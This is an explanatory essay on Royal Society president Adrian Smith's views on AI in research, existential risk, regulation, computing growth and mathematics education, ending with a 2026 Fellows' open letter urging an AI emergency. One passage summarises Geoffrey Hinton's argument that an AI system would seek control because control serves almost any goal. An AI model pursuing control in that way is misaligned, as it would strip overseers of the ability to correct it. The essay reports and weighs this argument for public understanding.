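Others discussed how to get more research checked. Mark Kelson, a statistician at Exeter, proposed random checks of recent papers to see whether the authors had shared usable data and code. Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist, thought AI could help reproduce published work, and pointed out that human researchers also make errors and report their methods badly. Her suggestion would help only if scientists could test the AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor wanted public funders and policymakers to protect research from undue commercial influence.

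In November 2024 the Society held another forum on AI in science, this time jointly with Google DeepMind. Smith mentioned it in one sentence of his address to the Fellows that month, praising the "glittering array" of scientists and thinkers who had discussed how AI was advancing science and benefiting society. Google DeepMind was an obvious partner, since Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had just won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The company also belongs to Alphabet, one of the four companies whose influence over research the Society's working group had singled out six months earlier.

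## What does he think of AI's benefits, risks and regulation?

Smith welcomes AI as a research tool, is sceptical of talk about human extinction, and has said more about education than about regulation. He gave these views mostly between November 2023 and September 2025, in a post on the Royal Society's website, his yearly addresses to the Fellows and an evidence session in the House of Lords. He did not make a detailed argument about AI policy in any of these, and some of his most quotable remarks were quick answers to peers' questions.

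### Benefits for research

Smith claims that AI reverses the order in which scientists work. He told the Lords Science and Technology Committee in September 2025 that a scientist used to sit in an armchair, think of a hypothesis and collect 30 pieces of data to test it, a description he called "a slight parody of the past". Now, he said, in fields from cosmology to genetics, "the data is there to give you the hypotheses". Machine learning finds patterns in the data, and scientists then work out which patterns are meaningful. He expected this to speed up drug discovery.

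A hypothesis drawn from one set of data still needs to be tested on different data. Suppose a researcher checks a million genetic variants for a link to a disease that none of them affects. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50,000 variants will look linked by chance. Geneticists therefore use a much stricter threshold, conventionally 5 in 100 million, which would produce 0.05 false links on average in the same search. They also try to repeat the result in a second group of people. So AI may change where ideas come from, but scientists still have to test them, and people still choose which data to collect. Smith recognised part of this problem when he asked how a "black box" could fit with science's standards of reproducibility, openness and understanding.

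He was relaxed about AI doing scientists' paperwork. If a brilliant academic could give a chatbot a few sentences and get back a grant application, he said, "bring it on". He thought peer review was close to breaking down because too few people would do it unpaid, and he saw considerable potential for AI to sort papers before human reviewers read them. He was more tentative about this use, saying "We will suck it and see." He did not discuss the problem that easier applications mean more applications for the same reviewers.

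He also recalled an experiment from about 20 years earlier, in which a statistical analysis reproduced, within five minutes, the results of the national assessment of university research in physics and chemistry. This is a good reason to doubt that the assessment needs so much human labour, but a weaker reason to replace it, because researchers would start to aim for whichever statistics they knew counted.

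### Existential risk

In November 2023, just after the Bletchley Park summit, Smith wrote that hype about existential risk "risks distracting from challenges that we know need to be addressed". The challenges he listed were digital privacy, bias in decision-making tools, online misinformation and the effects on work. He acknowledged that some of the Society's Fellows had warned of existential risk, but did not describe their reasons or answer them.

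The best known of those Fellows is Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. He argues that digital systems have an advantage over brains because thousands of copies of one model can learn from different data and pool the results almost at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly, through language. He therefore expects AI to become more intelligent than people. He also argues that more control would help a system achieve almost any goal, so it would have a reason to seek control, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

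The step from intelligence to seeking control is the most disputed, because it depends on how developers train the systems and what safeguards they add. The argument is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Others shared Hinton's concern. In May 2023 he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and another Fellow, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

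People who worry about extinction often worry about nearer harms too. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, Hinton asked governments to give urgent attention to surveillance, cybercrime and autonomous weapons, then turned to the longer-term threat. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor who wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks with Hinton and others, said he saw governments and companies using data to control society as one of the biggest immediate risks. He still believed that, with care, AI's benefits would outweigh the downsides (University of Oxford, 2024).

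Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of Smith's claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. Throughout, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

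This is good evidence against Smith's claim as it applies to the public. It is less informative about ministers and officials, who have limited time and money and may have to drop one problem to work on another. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. The government's AI Safety Institute dropped its work on bias in 2025, but it was turning towards security and crime at the time, so this is weak evidence that talk of extinction was responsible. Smith offered no evidence for his claim.

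A year after the post, he sounded more neutral. In *Anniversary Day Address 2024*, Smith (2024) told the Fellows that some of them believed AI posed an existential threat and others believed its benefits would be "many, varied and rich". He took this disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the newest research is, and offered the Society as a convener and a place for open, evidence-based debate. The two groups overlap more than he implied. Hassabis, whose Nobel Prize Smith had praised earlier in the address, had signed the statement on extinction and was also one of AI's leading enthusiasts.

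Smith's role probably changed more than his view. In 2023 he gave his own opinion of the alarm, and in 2024 he spoke as the chair of a divided membership. He did not withdraw the earlier criticism or say that Hinton had persuaded him. In 2025 he mentioned worries about general AI to the Lords only to predict that shortages of electricity and water would hold the technology back.

### Medical algorithms and regulation

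Smith judges how important it is to understand why an AI system gave a particular output by what happens if the system is wrong. He told the Lords that nobody much minds if a chess program cannot explain its moves, but people might worry about an AI surgeon that could not explain why it was operating. He asked whether Britain, which had long had committees on the safety of medicines, now needed "a committee of the safety of algorithms for medicine".

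Britain set up its first committee of that kind in 1963, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The comparison is useful, but it weakens the case for explainability, because doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work once trials have shown that the benefits outweigh the harms. A similar committee for algorithms could approve one that nobody could explain if it did well enough in trials. The committee would also face a problem that drug regulators mostly avoid. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can update an algorithm, and a hospital can use it on patients unlike those in the trial.

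Smith suggested the committee in the form of a question and did not say what powers it should have. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency already regulated much medical software as medical devices. Later that month, the agency set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

He was more definite about regulation in general. He wanted the government to go through existing rules "piece by piece" and ask whether each one, however well meant, was holding back innovation in Britain when other countries had no such rule. When Baroness Northover asked for an example, he chose agriculture, where he thought rules prompted by fears about human genetic manipulation might be blocking useful work on crops and livestock. He did not name any AI rule to repeal. For AI, he wanted both innovation and some protection, and said the choice between them needed a much wider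 social debate than the Society could hold alone.

Smith does not oppose regulating AI, and in 2023 he wrote that everyone had a part in its "responsible development and regulation". But he never said whether the UK should have a general AI law or whether developers should need permission to release a powerful model.

### What the UK should own, share or buy

Smith told the Lords that Britain has no Google or Microsoft, and that frontier AI research needs "armies of PhD students" as well as computing power. He wanted a serious national debate about which technologies the UK could own and lead, which it was good at but needed partners for, and which it would have to buy or rent. The government's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy already had a similar scheme, called "own, collaborate, access", but Smith complained that he did not see anyone applying the idea systematically.

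Smith did not say where AI fits in his scheme, but his remarks about scale suggest that the UK should rent the largest models, or at best build them with partners. The UK has a stronger case for leading in uses of AI that depend on data it already holds, such as the genetic and health records of half a million volunteers in UK Biobank. A foreign company or its government can raise the price of a rented model or cut off access to it. To be useful, Smith's scheme would therefore need to consider how badly the country would suffer without a technology, as well as how good the country is at making it.

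### Electricity and cooling water

In his one forecast about AI's future, Smith told the committee that developers would not find enough electricity and cooling water to keep expanding their data centres, "so it will come to a natural end".

There was little sign of that a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The largest data centre operating in September 2026 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly the output of a large power station.

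However, growth had slowed. Sales of new computing power had been growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch expected the rise in capacity for agents to slow too. Possible causes include shortages of electricity, chips or money, and the difficulty of growing sixfold from a larger base.

Smith's arithmetic must be right over a long enough period. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and chips do 40 per cent more work per unit of electricity each year, demand for electricity grows about 1.8 times a year. After ten years it would be more than 300 times as large. But he gave no date or level at which growth would stop, so nobody can plan around the forecast. It also offers little reassurance to anyone worried about powerful AI, because a system could become dangerous well before the electricity runs out, and better training methods can improve models without more computing power.

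### Education

Smith's main remedy is education, a view he held long before ChatGPT. In 2017 he reviewed whether all pupils in England should study mathematics to 18. He recommended aiming for that within ten years but did not want to make it compulsory yet, because schools lacked the teachers and the right courses.

AI gave him further reasons. He expects many of the best new jobs to involve data and digital skills, and he thinks people need to understand probability to judge what an algorithm tells them. For example, a system might detect 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag 9 per cent of healthy people. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 have cancer, it will correctly flag nine of them and wrongly flag about 89 others. A patient it flags therefore has only about a one in eleven chance of having cancer, which surprises most people who hear that the system detects 90 per cent of cancers.

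He told the Lords that schools taught "as if computers were never invented". In 2024 he had called for a new curriculum combining mathematics with data, computing and AI, and for all pupils to continue with some form of mathematics and science to 18. Smith (2025), in *Anniversary Day Address 2025*, added that data skills should spread into subjects as different as history, design and PE. He thought schools would never solve the shortage of mathematics teachers by recruitment, because graduates could earn far more elsewhere. Teaching data skills in other subjects would help, because biology and psychology teachers had usually learned some statistics at university and could teach it as part of their own subjects.

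Governments have disappointed Smith. Rishi Sunak promised mathematics to 18, but the plan ended when the government changed. Smith called Labour's curriculum review "timid, half-hearted and not ambitious enough" two months before its final report. When the report came out, a group of Fellows protested in the Royal Society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2025), pointing out that almost half of working-age adults had numeracy skills no better than expected at the end of primary school. In December Smith told the Fellows that an opportunity had been lost.

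Ministers accepted some of his agenda. In their response to the review, they promised lessons on spotting misinformation and said they would explore a qualification in data science and AI for 16- to 18-year-olds. But an optional qualification would not address Smith's complaint, which was about those who wouldn't choose it.

Smith expects schools to help most with misinformation. In *Anniversary Day Address 2023*, Smith (2023) warned that AI could make false claims a greater threat to elections, but admitted that nobody knew how dangerous such claims were. The Society's 2022 report had suggested that only about one person in 20 disputed the scientific position on COVID-19 vaccines or climate change. By 2025 he was calling a generation of school leavers who could think critically "the ultimate solution".

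Some evidence suggests that schools can teach this. In a Ugandan trial that Allen Nsangi and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2017, researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools either to lessons on judging health claims or to normal teaching. Afterwards 69 per cent of children who had the lessons passed a test of those skills, compared with 27 per cent of the others. The test did not measure whether children would judge a claim without being asked, such as while scrolling through social media.

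Education is also slow. A child who starts school in 2027 will not leave until about 2040, and most of the people now sharing false claims have already finished school. Smith accepted that something else was needed in the meantime and thought the Society might have to "influence the influencers". He seriously suggested that science needed an advocate like Taylor Swift. He also admitted that the Society had not properly collected data on how misinformation works.

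### Evidence and politics

Smith firmly believed that in public debate the Society should only tell decision-makers what scientists understand and where they are uncertain. He told the Lords that science can describe the effects of global warming but cannot determine what a government's policy on gas boilers should be. He thought taking political positions would be the quickest way for the Society to lose its reputation and coherence.

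Lord Borwick objected that where to draw the line was itself a political decision. Smith more or less agreed, replying that "the political decision of this president is to not be political". He called the line fuzzy and said the Society's 1,800 Fellows did not all agree on where it lay. He himself usually stayed well back from it.

In practice the rule had a large exception for science and education. Smith campaigned for more research money, cheaper visas, a return to the EU's research programme and a new school curriculum, all of which are government policies from which some people gain and others lose. He told the peers that the government should spend more on science than on nurses. The rule also allowed the Society to contradict politicians on matters of fact. In his last address he promised that it would "call out" President Trump for describing climate science as a con.

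This rule is hard to apply to AI. Scientists can measure how often a model gives false medical advice, and elected politicians should decide whether to ban it. But scientists who think a technology may kill everyone will find it hard to report their estimate without also arguing for a policy.

### The call to declare an emergency

On 16 September 2026, nine months after Smith left office, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members wrote to his successor, Sir Paul Nurse. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity. They said none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not be an original signatory because he had worked with the industry. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal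 Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and about 500 more mathematicians eventually endorsed it.

The signatories wanted the Society to publicly recognise the situation as an emergency and use its authority to convince the government and the media. They proposed no regulations or moratorium, as Kovalenko (2026) noted in a Ukrainian summary of the press coverage. As evidence from their own subject, they wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open problems at the forefront of research (quoted in Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). They cited an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They reasoned that if AI could advance this quickly in mathematics, warnings about cyberattacks,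 autonomous weapons and biological agents were not exaggerated.

The letter responds directly to the charge of hype. Green (2026) wrote in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismissed such warnings as AI companies promoting themselves, but that mathematicians could see the speed of progress independently. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician and a Fellow, and his colleagues are well placed to judge a proof, and the progress they saw came within a year of Smith's prediction that growth would come to a natural end. Their expertise helps less with the rest of the argument, because a model's ability to prove theorems does not show whether people can control it or how easily someone could use it to make a weapon.

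Smith's rule would have allowed the Society to publish an assessment of what the new models could do and how uncertain the dangers were. Calling the situation an "emergency" goes further, because it implies that the risk is unacceptable and that the government should act at once. But the letter left politicians to decide what to do, so it was closer to his rule than a demand for a ban would have been. Disagreement among the Fellows was the likelier obstacle. Forty-two people are about 2 per cent of the membership Smith described, and two years earlier he had told the members that they were divided on the question.

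The Society's most visible response was a conference on AI and mathematics on 29 October, which Green convened with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating. About 300 people filled the Society's lecture hall and more than 700 joined online. Green opened by saying that mathematics might be heading for a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Luckhurst thought it unclear whether the signatories had wanted a conference in response.

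On 16 November the Society published a summary of the meeting. The American computer scientist Richard DeMillo quoted the Society's description of the meeting in his blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026). The meeting covered mathematical discovery, proof checking, human understanding, publishing, recognition and early-career researchers' prospects. According to the description, the summary records the range of views expressed. The description does not mention an emergency or the risk of extinction.
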